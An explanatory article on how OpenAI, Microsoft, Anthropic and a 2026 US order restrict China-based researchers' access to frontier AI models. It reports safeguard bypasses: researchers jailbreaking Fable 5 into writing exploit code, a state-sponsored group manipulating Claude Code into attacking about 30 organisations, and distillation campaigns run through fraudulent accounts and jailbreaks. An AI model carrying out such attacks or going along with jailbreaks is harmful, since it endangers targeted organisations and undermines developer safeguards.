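# Restrictions on China-based researchers' access to Western frontier AI models

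## API access and OpenAI's block on China in July 2024

The leading American AI companies do not offer their models in China. OpenAI began blocking programs in China from using its models in July 2024, and in September 2025 Anthropic barred organisations under Chinese control wherever they operate. OpenAI's block is based on location, so it affects academics who study AI safety as well as companies that compete with OpenAI. Defenders of such restrictions mostly cite the risks of copying and of misuse by a rival state. Critics reply that the restrictions stop researchers in China from checking the models, and that everyone has an interest in those checks. Most of the evidence about the restrictions' effects concerns companies and app developers, with much less on researchers.

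### What an API is, and why safety research needs one

Most people use AI models through a chat window, but programs use them through an API (application programming interface). To get API access, a developer opens an account and receives a key, a long secret string that identifies the account. The developer's program sends text and the key over the internet to the provider's endpoint, the network address for requests to that model. The model stays on the provider's servers, which run it and send back the answer, and the provider charges the account according to the amount of text.

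Safety researchers need an API mainly because a model's answers vary. Models usually pick each word partly at random, so the same question can bring a refusal once and a full answer the next time. If a trick draws out a harmful answer once in 50 attempts on average, a researcher who tries it ten times has about an 18% chance of seeing it work (1 − 0.98¹⁰). With 200 attempts, the chance is about 98%. A real study repeats this over hundreds of questions and several models, which can take tens of thousands of requests, too many to type by hand. A program can also hold everything constant except the variable under study, and log each question and answer so that another laboratory can repeat the work. A chat window gives the researcher less control, since the provider may add instructions that the user does not see or may change the model.

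Much of this work is evaluation, which means measuring what a model can do, or how it behaves, on a fixed set of tasks. Red-teaming means trying to make a model behave harmfully in order to find its weaknesses. A jailbreak is a prompt or technique that gets a model to answer a request its developer trained it to refuse. Distillation means training one model on another's outputs to copy its abilities. Like a large evaluation, it takes many API requests, so the two may look similar to the provider.

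Location matters in this way only for closed models, which people can use only through the servers of the developer or a licensed cloud company. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its trained parameters, or "weights", which anyone can download and run on their own machines. The developer then cannot see users' requests or cut off their access. Chinese open-weight models pose the same difficulty in the United States. In a joint report on Chinese AI, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that these models are already widely used across the American economy and that much of this use is hard to track. Researchers in China can still download open-weight models, so the restrictions block their access only to closed ones, which include the flagship models of OpenAI and Anthropic.

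### How a provider restricts by place

OpenAI publishes a list of the countries and territories where it supports its API, and any place not on the list is unsupported. It publishes no separate list of unsupported places, so the policy excludes China without naming it.

OpenAI can enforce its list of supported countries at several points. According to OpenAI's *Why can't I sign up due to "unsupported country"?*, someone who tries to open an account or create an API key from an unsupported region gets an error message. Under OpenAI's *ChatGPT and API services in unsupported countries and territories*, customers who pay with a method from outside the supported countries lose access. The same rules cover people who offer access to others from an unsupported country, so resellers there risk suspension. A provider can also send a code to the customer's phone and reject numbers from certain countries,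 though OpenAI's current rules on unsupported countries do not mention phone numbers.

OpenAI also checks the location of each request. Every request comes from an IP address, a number that identifies an internet connection, and databases match these addresses to places with fair but imperfect accuracy. The check also applies to people from supported countries. OpenAI's *I'm traveling to a different country and I can't access ChatGPT* warns account holders that they may have trouble logging in while in an unsupported region. Some still see the error after they return home, and OpenAI advises them to clear their browser's cookies.

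An IP address identifies the machine that makes the final connection to OpenAI, which may be far from the person making the request. This explains much of what happened in the summer of 2024.

### The emails and the block

OpenAI left mainland China and Hong Kong off its list of supported countries and territories from the day it released ChatGPT in November 2022. Users there opened accounts and obtained API keys through virtual private networks (VPNs), which route a connection through another country. Some reported bans on their ChatGPT accounts in April 2023, according to Caixin Global's *OpenAI Enforces Harsher API Restrictions on Unsupported Countries* (2024).

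*OpenAI Pulls the Plug on China*, Lu's article for the newsletter ChinaTalk, described API access from China as "hit and miss". Developers reported that OpenAI blocked the ChatGPT website for Chinese addresses, but that their API calls went through without a VPN, though they sometimes failed. Lu took the failures as a sign that OpenAI may have known about the traffic. It was unclear why the company had not blocked the API as well.

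On 24 June 2024, developers began receiving an email from OpenAI saying that its data showed API traffic from a region it did not support. OpenAI would take "additional measures" to block such traffic from 9 July, and anyone who wanted to keep using the service would have to do so from a supported region, according to the text in Slashdot's *OpenAI To Pull Plug on 'Unsupported' Nations Like China From July 9*. The Chinese newspaper Securities Times counted 161 countries and regions where the API was then available. The notable exclusions were China, Hong Kong, Russia, Iran and North Korea, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI to restrict API access for unsupported countries in July*.

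People outside those places also received the warning. The Hong Kong technology site unwire.hk (2024) collected complaints from users in Spain and Switzerland, both supported countries. It also quoted a developer who used the API only from a server in America and from the Ukrainian city of Dnipro.

For example, a developer asked in the OpenAI forum thread *Identifying API Keys with Traffic from Unsupported Regions* how to find the source of such traffic. The developer's app ran on Cloudflare Workers, which runs code on machines in hundreds of locations, generally close to the visitor. Another participant suggested that visitors from an unsupported region were reaching a nearby machine, which then contacted OpenAI from there. After repeated inquiries, OpenAI support told the developer that about 5% of the traffic had probably come from China, Hong Kong and Macau before 2 June. The developer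 restricted the app to visitors from supported countries, but could not find out whether this had solved the problem.

OpenAI could at least as easily make the opposite error and fail to block a developer in China whose requests came from a server abroad. Developers with overseas servers reported no immediate effect, according to Caixin Global. Those who spoke to Lu said OpenAI had only made an existing barrier official. Many of them already used a VPN or a relay service, an unofficial reseller that forwards requests from an allowed location. Chinese AI companies offered free usage to OpenAI customers who switched. Lu expected the change to mostly affect companies whose apps were a thin layer over ChatGPT and Chinese developers who trained their own models on OpenAI's outputs. Lu's account does not mention academic researchers, so it gives little indication of how many of them lost access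 in July 2024.

An OpenAI spokeswoman said the company was taking further steps to block API traffic from regions where it did not support access, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Warns it Will Block Access to AI Tools From China* (2024). Her statement did not explain why China was unsupported or why OpenAI chose that summer to enforce the rule, and Bloomberg called the trigger unclear.

Outsiders supplied the reasons, and they differed:

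- The Decoder read the block as an effort to curb misuse. OpenAI had recently reported covert propaganda campaigns that used its models, by actors from Russia, China, Iran and Israel. (Israel is not among the absentees that The Decoder names, so the fit is loose.)
- Lu suggested that OpenAI might be worried about Chinese developers using its outputs to improve their own models, or about model extraction, in which an attacker reconstructs parts of a model from its answers. The researcher Nicholas Carlini had extracted one component of two older OpenAI models for less than $20. Lu added that there was little evidence of foreign adversaries using such attacks.
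- Lu also pointed to Washington. In January 2024 the Commerce Department had proposed that cloud companies verify their foreign customers. In May, Reuters reported that the department was planning export controls on closed models, and a group of lawmakers introduced a bill that would allow such controls.

OpenAI confirmed none of these. The timing makes the third seem plausible, but the measures Lu lists were still proposals and plans, and Microsoft, which is subject to the same government, kept selling the same models to customers in China. American law is therefore unlikely to have required the block. It looks more like a choice OpenAI made in anticipation of possible rules.

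### The Azure exception

OpenAI's list applies only to its own service. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest backer, has the right to resell OpenAI's models through its cloud platform, Azure, and chooses its own customers. In June 2024 Microsoft's local office said that nothing had changed in Hong Kong and that OpenAI, as an independent company, made its own decisions, according to the South China Morning Post's *Microsoft maintains AI services in Hong Kong*. PYMNTS's *Microsoft Won’t Follow OpenAI in Blocking China’s Access to AI Models* reports that a spokesperson said the same about China. According to Lu, Microsoft also sought the customers OpenAI was cutting off. On 25 June it published a step-by-step guide on the Chinese platform WeChat for moving from OpenAI's API to Azure. Lu attributed the difference to incentives, since OpenAI was a start-up with no sales quota to meet in China, while Microsoft's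 Azure team had one in every region.

Accounts differ on where the models ran. Lu and the newsletter article *OpenAI Blocks China and Elsewhere* linked the offer to the version of Azure that the Chinese company 21Vianet operates inside the country. Microsoft told the South China Morning Post and PYMNTS that it served these customers from models deployed elsewhere. Microsoft's current documentation fits that account better. It describes the 21Vianet cloud as physically separate and independently operated, and its notes on AI products in that cloud do not mention Azure OpenAI. This omission is weak evidence by itself, because the document covers differences between the 21Vianet cloud and global Azure and is not a full catalogue. Most likely, a company in China signs up with Microsoft and its requests go to a data centre abroad.

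Microsoft ended Azure OpenAI for individual developers in mainland China on 21 October 2024, citing regulatory requirements, but kept it for enterprises, according to Yicai Global's *Microsoft to Stop Azure OpenAI Service for Individual Developers in China*. Feng, in *Microsoft closes Azure subscription for individuals to access OpenAI in mainland China*, called it the only legitimate way these users could reach OpenAI's services. This change probably matters more to researchers than the July block, because a doctoral student with a personal Azure subscription could lawfully test OpenAI's models until that October. It is unclear whether Microsoft accepts Chinese universities as enterprise customers.

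The route remains open to large companies, and their use of it is growing. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, has generally been Microsoft's biggest AI customer in recent years and largely uses OpenAI models, according to Bloomberg Law's *Microsoft Makes Big AI Inroads in China by Selling OpenAI Models* (2026). Its spending on Microsoft's AI and cloud services was on track to exceed $1 billion a year. Microsoft considered leaving China in 2023 but stayed, partly because it earns substantial revenue from companies like ByteDance that need Western technology for their overseas operations, according to people familiar with the matter who spoke to Reuters in AsiaOne's *Microsoft retreats in China* (2026).

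In November 2026 ByteDance was in advanced talks to spend roughly $500 million more with Microsoft, primarily on OpenAI models, according to The Information's *Microsoft Nears $500 Million Deal to Sell AI to ByteDance, Irking OpenAI*. According to ChinaTechNews.com's *ByteDance nears $500m Azure deal for OpenAI models, The Information reports* (2026), Microsoft does not apply OpenAI's restrictions to customers like ByteDance, and OpenAI has complained to Microsoft that Chinese firms are distilling its models. Microsoft believes ByteDance uses the models mainly for tasks such as software development, the Yicai reporter 吕 (2026) wrote in *字节跳动拟追加5亿美元微软云服务合同*. 吕 added on 19 November that the two companies had not yet completed the deal.

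By then the sale had become a political issue in Washington. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, opposed it in a committee press release, *Moolenaar* (2026). Lawmakers also asked Microsoft for a briefing, according to CNA's *US lawmakers seek Microsoft briefing on reported AI deal talks with ByteDance* (2026). The Azure route therefore depends on Microsoft's willingness to keep it open, which is now under pressure from both Congress and OpenAI.

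### China's own restrictions

Users in China face two barriers: OpenAI's list and the Chinese government's national firewall, which restricts foreign websites. The news site TechStory cites the firewall as the reason people in China cannot open ChatGPT. In Lu's chronology, OpenAI acted first. The company shut China out at launch, and the clearest official signal from Beijing came in February 2023, when Nikkei Asia reported that regulators had told Tencent, Ant Group and other technology companies not to offer ChatGPT services to the public. But the firewall evidently did not stop all API traffic, since developers were reaching OpenAI's API without a VPN as late as the first half of 2024.

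China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which took effect on 15 August 2023, also regulate AI services offered to the public in China. A provider whose service could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities, and the government can act against foreign services that break the rules. A Chinese start-up that builds a public chatbot on an OpenAI model therefore faces restrictions from the Chinese government as well as from OpenAI.

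The measures exempt companies, research institutions and other organisations that do not offer a service to the domestic public. A university group that queries a foreign model for its own experiments is therefore not subject to the registration rule, but it still has to get its requests through the firewall and past OpenAI's checks.

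## Anthropic's 2025 ownership rule and whom the rules now catch

OpenAI blocks access by location, which does not stop a Chinese company that sets up a subsidiary in a supported country. Anthropic's rules had the same gap until 4 September 2025, when the company added a test of who controls the customer. Access to Claude, Anthropic's family of models, can therefore depend on who owns a researcher's employer as well as where the researcher works.

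### The ownership rule

Anthropic already prohibited the use of its models in China. According to Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025), companies from restricted regions kept using them, for instance through subsidiaries in other countries. Anthropic worried that governments such as China's could force these companies to share data, and that the companies might use Claude to improve their own models.

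The new rule bars any company or organisation whose ownership structure lets it be controlled from a region where Anthropic does not offer its products. Anthropic added that this includes entities "more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in unsupported regions". Other forms of control may also count. For example, if a Chinese company held 40% of a firm's shares but could appoint most of its directors, Anthropic could still treat the firm as Chinese-controlled.

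The ban took effect immediately and also covers customers who use Claude through another company's cloud, according to Outlook Business' *Anthropic Bars Companies Majority-Owned by Chinese Entities from Buying its AI Services*. The Financial Times expected that the ban could affect ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba, and pointed to a growing number of Chinese subsidiaries in Singapore that acquire American technology, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic bans companies majority controlled by China, Russia, Iran and North Korea*.

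The rule applies to every region missing from Anthropic's list of supported locations, although China is the company's main example. The list, *Where can I access Claude?*, includes Singapore and Taiwan but not mainland China, Hong Kong or Macau. Ethiopia is also missing, so a British company with an Ethiopian parent would lose access if Anthropic applied the rule as written.

Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* require business customers to follow a separate policy on supported regions, and Anthropic can suspend customers if it reasonably believes that they or their users have broken that policy. Customers must also cooperate with reasonable requests to verify their identity and how they use the service. The terms themselves contain no ownership percentage. Anthropic's consumer terms require individual users to follow the same regional policy.

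### An ownership chain with numbers

Suppose a company in Beijing owns 80% of a holding company in Singapore, and the holding company owns 70% of a research laboratory in London. The Beijing company's indirect share of the laboratory is 0.80 × 0.70 = 56%. This is more than 50%, so the laboratory cannot use Claude.

Suppose both stakes are 60%. The indirect share is 0.60 × 0.60 = 36%, which is below the threshold. But the Beijing company owns most of the holding company, which owns most of the laboratory, so the Beijing company can probably decide what the laboratory does. Anthropic did not specify in its announcement whether to multiply the stakes or follow the chain of majority owners. The difference may not matter much in practice, since the general ban on organisations under Chinese control would probably cover this laboratory anyway.

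If the holding company were in Hong Kong, there would be no need to multiply ownership stakes, because a company headquartered in an unsupported region would directly own 60% of the laboratory.

Other cases are harder to settle from the announcement:

- Three unrelated Chinese companies each own 20% of a laboratory. Together they own 60%, and Anthropic's wording refers to "companies" in the plural, which suggests adding the stakes. But none of the three controls the laboratory alone.
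- A Chinese and a British company each own exactly 50% of a joint venture. This is not more than 50%, so the answer depends on what Anthropic means by control, which it did not define.
- The founders of a start-up in London live in Shanghai and own its shares personally. The 50% line concerns shares that companies own, so it does not clearly apply. The general ban might.

The rule is hard to apply to universities because they usually have no shareholders. It covers "organizations" as well as companies, so a Chinese university's branch campus in Malaysia could plausibly count as Chinese-controlled, even though nobody could calculate an ownership percentage for it. A professor at a British university who receives a grant from a Chinese company appears to be unaffected, because the rule concerns ownership and control and does not mention funding.

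Anthropic also did not explain how it checks who owns a customer. Subsidiaries of large Chinese companies are easy to recognise, but private firms with several layers of owners are not, so enforcement probably depends a lot on what customers disclose.

### Location, ownership and nationality

A restriction can depend on where users are, who controls their organisation, or what nationality they hold. These tests affect different people, though people often describe all three as a ban on "Chinese users". A location test excludes an American who works in Shanghai. An ownership test excludes a French engineer at ByteDance's office in Paris. A Chinese citizen at an American university passes both, and only a nationality test would exclude them.

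OpenAI's published rules on unsupported countries contain no ownership or nationality test. Anthropic applies both a location test and an ownership test. Neither company's models were subject to a nationality test until June 2026, when the US government imposed one on two of Anthropic's models.

### The June 2026 order

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a few trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity.

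Three days later, US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to suspend all access to both models by foreign nationals, according to *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis by the British defence think tank RUSI. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the order applied inside the United States as well as abroad, and even to the company's own foreign employees. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the letter. The order was the first export control aimed at specific AI models, according to Chow's *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks* (2026).

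The order applied to foreign nationals generally, not only Chinese citizens. A Canadian in Toronto and a Chinese citizen in California both lost the right to use the models. American export law can treat the release of controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States as an export, which lawyers call a "deemed export". Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a law firm's guide for companies, warned that such a release could happen indirectly. For example, a foreign employee might use an internal tool that passes requests to a controlled model through an API. A university laboratory with students from several countries and one shared API key would have the same problem.

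Anthropic withdrew both models from everyone, including Americans. The order took effect immediately, and the company had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Verifying nationality is especially difficult through an API. When a company builds an app on Claude, Anthropic can identify the company from its API key but does not necessarily know who is using the app or their nationality. Anthropic's other models remained available, so most research on Claude could continue.

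Accounts of the reasons for the order differ. Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating an exploit. Anthropic's tests found that several less capable models, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, could identify the same vulnerabilities. On this evidence, foreigners without access to Fable 5 could still have used other models to find them.

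David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, gave a different account. He said that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused a request to fix the problem or withdraw the model, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic export limits ‘partly’ due to suspicions over Chinese access* (2026). The newspaper also cited a report by the news site Semafor that officials acted partly because they suspected a China-linked group had accessed Mythos 5. Semafor attributed this to one person familiar with the matter, so it is weak evidence that China was a motive for the order.

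Access returned in stages. Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, which blocked the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. The government approved Mythos 5 for a group of American organisations on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Anthropic restored access to both models the next day, 19 days after the order. The Commerce Department dropped its licence requirement after Anthropic agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. These commitments included giving government evaluators early access to its most capable models and notifying officials quickly of serious jailbreaks.

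Fable 5 became available again to users of all nationalities, but the location and ownership tests still applied. The order changed little for researchers in China, who had no official access to lose, but it mattered more to foreign researchers elsewhere. RUSI pointed out that the US government could now cut off even users in allied countries from a frontier model overnight.

### Identity checks

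Anthropic began checking identities for some consumer accounts in April 2026, two months before the order, and a privacy policy that took effect on 8 July formalised the checks for the Free, Pro and Max plans, according to Gadget Review's *Claude Users Could Be Forced to Verify With Government ID*.

Anthropic checks users' identities selectively. Under its *Identity verification on Claude*, it may ask a user for verification when they try to use certain capabilities, or as part of routine checks. The user then shows a physical identity document with a photograph, such as a passport, driving licence or national identity card, and may also have to take a live selfie with a phone. Photocopies and student cards do not count. An outside company, Persona Identities, collects and holds the images. Anthropic has since added business verification, for which an organisation supplies its legal name,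 address and registration number.

These checks could partly help enforce the regional rules. An identity document shows who a person is but not where they are, since a Chinese passport holder may live in London or a British one in Beijing. A registration number could help Anthropic look up a company's owners, but Anthropic's guidance does not require organisations to provide ownership records.

The earliest version of Anthropic's ID verification guidance listed "account creation from an unsupported location" among the reasons for banning accounts after verification, according to the copy in Diffchecker's *April 13 -> June 21 Anthropic ID Verification Updates*. Nationality was not on the list. The current version gives repeated violations of the usage policy or terms of service as examples and no longer mentions location. Anthropic can presumably still ban accounts over location, since the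 terms include the regional policy.

The checks also would not have let Anthropic comply with the June order while keeping Fable 5 open to Americans. Most users had not gone through them, and an American driving licence usually does not show whether its holder is a citizen. To enforce a nationality test, Anthropic would have needed proof of citizenship from every user, including those who reach Claude through other companies' apps.

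### How the providers compare

Researchers can get closed models from the developer or through a large cloud company, and the rules sometimes differ. Organisations can use Claude through Amazon's AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry, according to Anthropic's *Deploy Claude confidently, wherever you are*. Going through a cloud company does not seem to loosen Anthropic's restrictions. Anthropic's (2024) terms for Claude on Google Cloud allowed its use only in countries that Anthropic supported, and the 2025 ownership rule also applies to cloud customers. The arrangement for OpenAI's models is different because Microsoft chooses its own customers for them.

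| Route to the model | Mainland China | Hong Kong | Chinese-owned firm in a supported country |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's own API | Unsupported | Unsupported | No ownership test in OpenAI's rules on unsupported countries |
| OpenAI models through Microsoft Azure | Enterprises only, since October 2024 | Available, according to Microsoft in June 2024 | Microsoft sells to ByteDance |
| Anthropic's own API | Unsupported | Unsupported | Not allowed if under Chinese control |
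| Claude through AWS, Google Cloud or Microsoft Foundry | Outside Anthropic's supported regions | Outside Anthropic's supported regions | Not allowed if under Chinese control, according to Outlook Business |

The largest difference, shown in the last column, is that ByteDance can buy OpenAI's models from Microsoft but cannot buy Claude from anyone under Anthropic's rules. If a laboratory owned by a Chinese company wanted to compare OpenAI's models with Claude, it would therefore have lawful access only to OpenAI's.

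### Six researchers

The rules do not mention most of the situations researchers are in. The cases below show how the rules apply as written, though a provider might decide some of them differently.

OpenAI and Anthropic both exclude **a professor at a university in Beijing** because of location. Citizenship makes no difference, so an American colleague there is excluded too. The remaining lawful route is Azure, which gives access only to OpenAI's models and requires Microsoft to accept the university as an enterprise customer.

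**A university in Hong Kong.** Hong Kong is on neither company's list, so its researchers face the same direct restrictions as those in Beijing. They probably have a better chance with Azure, which Microsoft kept open there in 2024. The July 2024 block also covered software that merely ran in the city, so Vercel, which hosts web applications, advised customers to exclude its Hong Kong data centre in a notice titled *OpenAI will not support the Hong Kong region (hkg1) for Functions*.

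Everyone on a Chinese-American joint campus in China, such as NYU Shanghai or Duke Kunshan University, is in an unsupported region, including visiting American students. An account from the American partner university does not help, because the location test still applies to account holders in China.

The position changes when a professor from the campus spends a summer in New York. If the professor uses the American university's account, this seems to pass both the location and ownership tests. If the account belongs to the joint campus, the customer is an organisation in China, and Anthropic would have good grounds to refuse it. The 50% ownership threshold is of little use here because the campus has two parent universities and no ordinary shareholders, and it is unclear which university Anthropic would regard as in control.

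**A laboratory in Singapore that a Chinese company wholly owns** cannot use Claude, even though Singapore is on Anthropic's list of supported locations. This is close to the case that Anthropic wrote its rule for. The rule applies regardless of purpose, so the laboratory cannot use Claude for safety research either. OpenAI's country rules contain no equivalent ownership test, and Microsoft might also sell the laboratory OpenAI's models, as it does to ByteDance.

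What an employee of the laboratory may do at home is less clear. As an individual in Singapore, the employee can apparently open a personal Claude account, but using it for the laboratory's experiments would defeat the purpose of the ownership rule, and Anthropic would probably object.

**A Chinese citizen at a university in the United States** passes the location and ownership tests and can normally use the same models as American classmates. During the June 2026 order, the student had no right to use Fable 5 or Mythos 5, but the classmates could not use them either because Anthropic had withdrawn both. If Anthropic had been able to verify nationality, the student might have been the only one in the laboratory without access. A similar order in the future would make the most difference in this case, particularly if the provider had better identity checks by then.

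**A Beijing student who visits London** can use Claude there as an individual, because the United Kingdom is on Anthropic's list of supported locations. But in 2025 Anthropic required new users to have a phone number from a supported location, so a Chinese number would not be enough. OpenAI's rule on payment methods could rule out the student's Chinese bank card.

The student may also be working for the university in Beijing. If the university pays for the account and directs the research, Anthropic could regard the university as the real customer and refuse access. If the student is working as a guest of a British laboratory and uses its account, Anthropic seems much less likely to refuse.

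In any case, the student loses permission to use the models on returning home. This seriously limits research, because reviewers often ask for further experiments months after the first ones. The student would then need to travel again or find someone abroad to run them.

### Research programmes

Both companies subsidise academic work, but the published rules of these programmes offer no exemption from the regional restrictions:

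- OpenAI offers up to $1,000 in API credits for research on responsible deployment, reducing risks and AI's effects on society. Applicants must be based in a country where it supports the API, according to OpenAI's *Researcher Access Program FAQ*.
- Faculty members and postdoctoral researchers can apply for a separate OpenAI programme, which opened for applications on 23 November 2026. Their institution must be in a supported country, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT for Academic Researchers*.
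- Anthropic's AI for Science Program gives up to $20,000 in API credits over six months. Under rules that Anthropic updated in August 2026, legal residents of China cannot apply. The rules do not name Hong Kong, but a researcher there would still be in an unsupported region and so could not use the credits.
- Anthropic also offers laboratories a discounted plan, with no charge for standard seats. The laboratory must be in a region where the plan is available, according to Anthropic's *Claude Team plan for scientists* (2026).

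Eligibility under the AI for Science rules depends on legal residence, so a Chinese citizen who lives in the United States can probably apply. But the rules do not define legal residence, so a student on a temporary visa might reasonably be unsure whether they qualify.

The programme most relevant to safety is Anthropic's External Researcher Access Program, which provides free API credits for research on AI safety and alignment but does not include models closed to the public.

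Anthropic applies its usual enforcement to researchers in its AI for Science programme, even those in supported countries. It may act against an account that sends too many prohibited requests, even if the purpose is red-teaming to find jailbreaks. OpenAI also holds researchers to its usage policy and tells those who think it has suspended them by mistake to appeal, according to its programme guidance. Researchers who study harmful behaviour can therefore lose access in London or Boston too, but unlike colleagues in Beijing, they can get an account in the first place.

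## The security case for the restrictions

The security case for the restrictions comes largely from Anthropic, which has explained its own restrictions at length. OpenAI did not explain in July 2024 why it excluded China. In its September 2025 announcement, Anthropic cited forced data sharing, copying and the use of foreign subsidiaries, and warned that applications built with Claude could serve China's military and intelligence services.

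Anthropic has a commercial interest in the argument. It competes with cheaper Chinese models, and much of the evidence comes from its own account records, which outsiders cannot inspect. Osmonbekov (2026), writing in Fortune, treated Anthropic's dispute with the Chinese company Alibaba as a question for Anthropic's planned share listing. But Anthropic also loses paying customers because of the restrictions. In *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, Chhabra (2025), its head of national security, told a Senate subcommittee that the company had put national security ahead of its near-term profits. Chhabra also urged Congress to consider similar restrictions for the whole industry, which would stop Anthropic's competitors from serving the customers it turns away.

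### Compulsion under Chinese law

Anthropic argues that companies under Chinese control cannot easily refuse the state's demands, whatever their staff would prefer. Chhabra cited China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 and its Cybersecurity Law, and said such laws can compel companies to work with the intelligence services and the People's Liberation Army (PLA).

A Claude customer never holds the model, so the Chinese state could not obtain it by compelling a customer to hand it over. The state could demand the customer's account key, saved answers and any software built with Claude. Neither Anthropic's announcement nor Chhabra's testimony gives an example of a company that handed over such material under compulsion. But such an order would probably be secret, so the lack of examples is not strong evidence that this never happens. The argument also applies to universities, since the Chinese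 state runs most of them.

### Military and cyber use

The clearest evidence of harm is an espionage campaign that Anthropic detected in September 2025 and reported that November. The company assessed with high confidence that a Chinese state-sponsored group was responsible. The group manipulated Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, into attacking about 30 organisations worldwide, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. According to Chhabra, the AI carried out 80–90% of the tactical work, and people stepped in only for strategic decisions. It found weaknesses in the targets' systems, exploited them and documented the stolen credentials. At the peak it made thousands of requests, often several per second.

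Anthropic was investigating the misuse of its own product. It had some reason to play down the spying, which makes its account more credible, although the account also supports policies the company wants. Anthropic already prohibited use from China, and the attackers gained access anyway. The campaign therefore shows that access can be dangerous, but not that regional rules keep state hackers out. At most, the rules force them to disguise themselves and give Anthropic a reason to close their accounts.

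The method has also spread beyond China. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), every class of attacker the company investigated between December 2025 and August 2026 had adopted it. One group, which Anthropic linked to Russian espionage, targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. Some criminals used API keys stolen from other companies. Checks on the account holder's location or ownership would not catch them, because the account belongs to the victim.

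The evidence of military use mostly concerns Chinese models. According to Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition between the United States and China, the PLA is buying commercial Chinese AI systems, including DeepSeek models that coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles and support cyberattacks. The US government nearly blacklisted DeepSeek for contributing to China's military and intelligence services, but the White House held back to avoid raising tensions (Collins, 2026, *The US almost blacklisted DeepSeek for contributing to China’s military and intelligence*). None of this evidence involves the PLA using Claude, so it supports restrictions on Claude mainly if Chinese companies use Claude to improve the models they supply to the military.

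### The distillation campaigns

AI companies routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones, which Anthropic considers legitimate. It objects when competitors distil Claude without permission and acquire its abilities for much less than they cost to develop. It also argues that the copies are unlikely to keep Claude's safeguards, such as those against helping to make biological weapons. If a competitor then publishes the weights, anyone can use the unprotected model.

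In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate over 16 million exchanges with Claude.

| Company | Exchanges | What it sought | How Anthropic identified it |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, ways to avoid politically sensitive topics | Request metadata led to specific researchers |
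| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Agents' reasoning and tool use, coding, data analysis, computer vision | Metadata matched the public profiles of senior staff |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding by agents, tool use | Metadata, infrastructure and the timing of its product plans |

MiniMax generated about four-fifths of the traffic, while DeepSeek, the best-known of the three, generated less than 1%. DeepSeek asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step, which produced examples that could help train another model. It also had Claude score answers against a set of criteria, and a model can learn from such scores which answers to prefer. Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax switched nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

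This account is fairly detailed, but Anthropic published its conclusions without the underlying records. Its competitors made similar accusations that month. OpenAI told members of a House committee that it had seen signs that DeepSeek was still trying to distil American models, according to Defense One (2026). Google described an attack that involved 100,000 queries to its Gemini model, according to Lawfare. These reports partly corroborate Anthropic's account because each company observed its own systems, but both companies share Anthropic's commercial interest.

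The White House took up the accusation on 23 April 2026, when its science adviser, Michael Kratsios, wrote in a memo that foreign entities, principally based in China, were running "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to distil American models. He said they used tens of thousands of proxy accounts to avoid detection, and jailbreaks to expose proprietary information. He also warned that distillation let these entities deliberately strip security protocols from the resulting models, according to ASIS International. He named no companies and cited government information without publishing it. He conceded that the copies do not reproduce the full capabilities of the American models, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology*.

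The memo promised that the government would share information with AI companies and explore ways to hold foreign actors accountable, but imposed no penalties. A day earlier, a House committee had advanced a bill that would create a public list of attackers and authorise sanctions against them, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*.

Anthropic made its next accusation in a letter to two senators dated 10 June. According to Euronext, Anthropic said that operators affiliated with Alibaba and its AI laboratory, Qwen, had generated more than 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts between 22 April and 5 June. The word "affiliated" leaves open whether Alibaba's management ordered the campaign. The total averages about 640,000 exchanges a day, and most of them must have come after the White House memo. According to Lawfare, Anthropic argued that such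 campaigns would help the PLA and let Chinese companies match the hacking abilities of its Mythos Preview model sooner.

In September, the NSA, the FBI and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency said that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai had sent millions of requests to Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, likely with the Chinese government's awareness, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*. Their statement is probably the best support for the accusations because the agencies have no AI model to sell, although they serve a government that is competing with China. The same month, Anthropic attributed 151 million exchanges to a single Alibaba operation, according to ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026).

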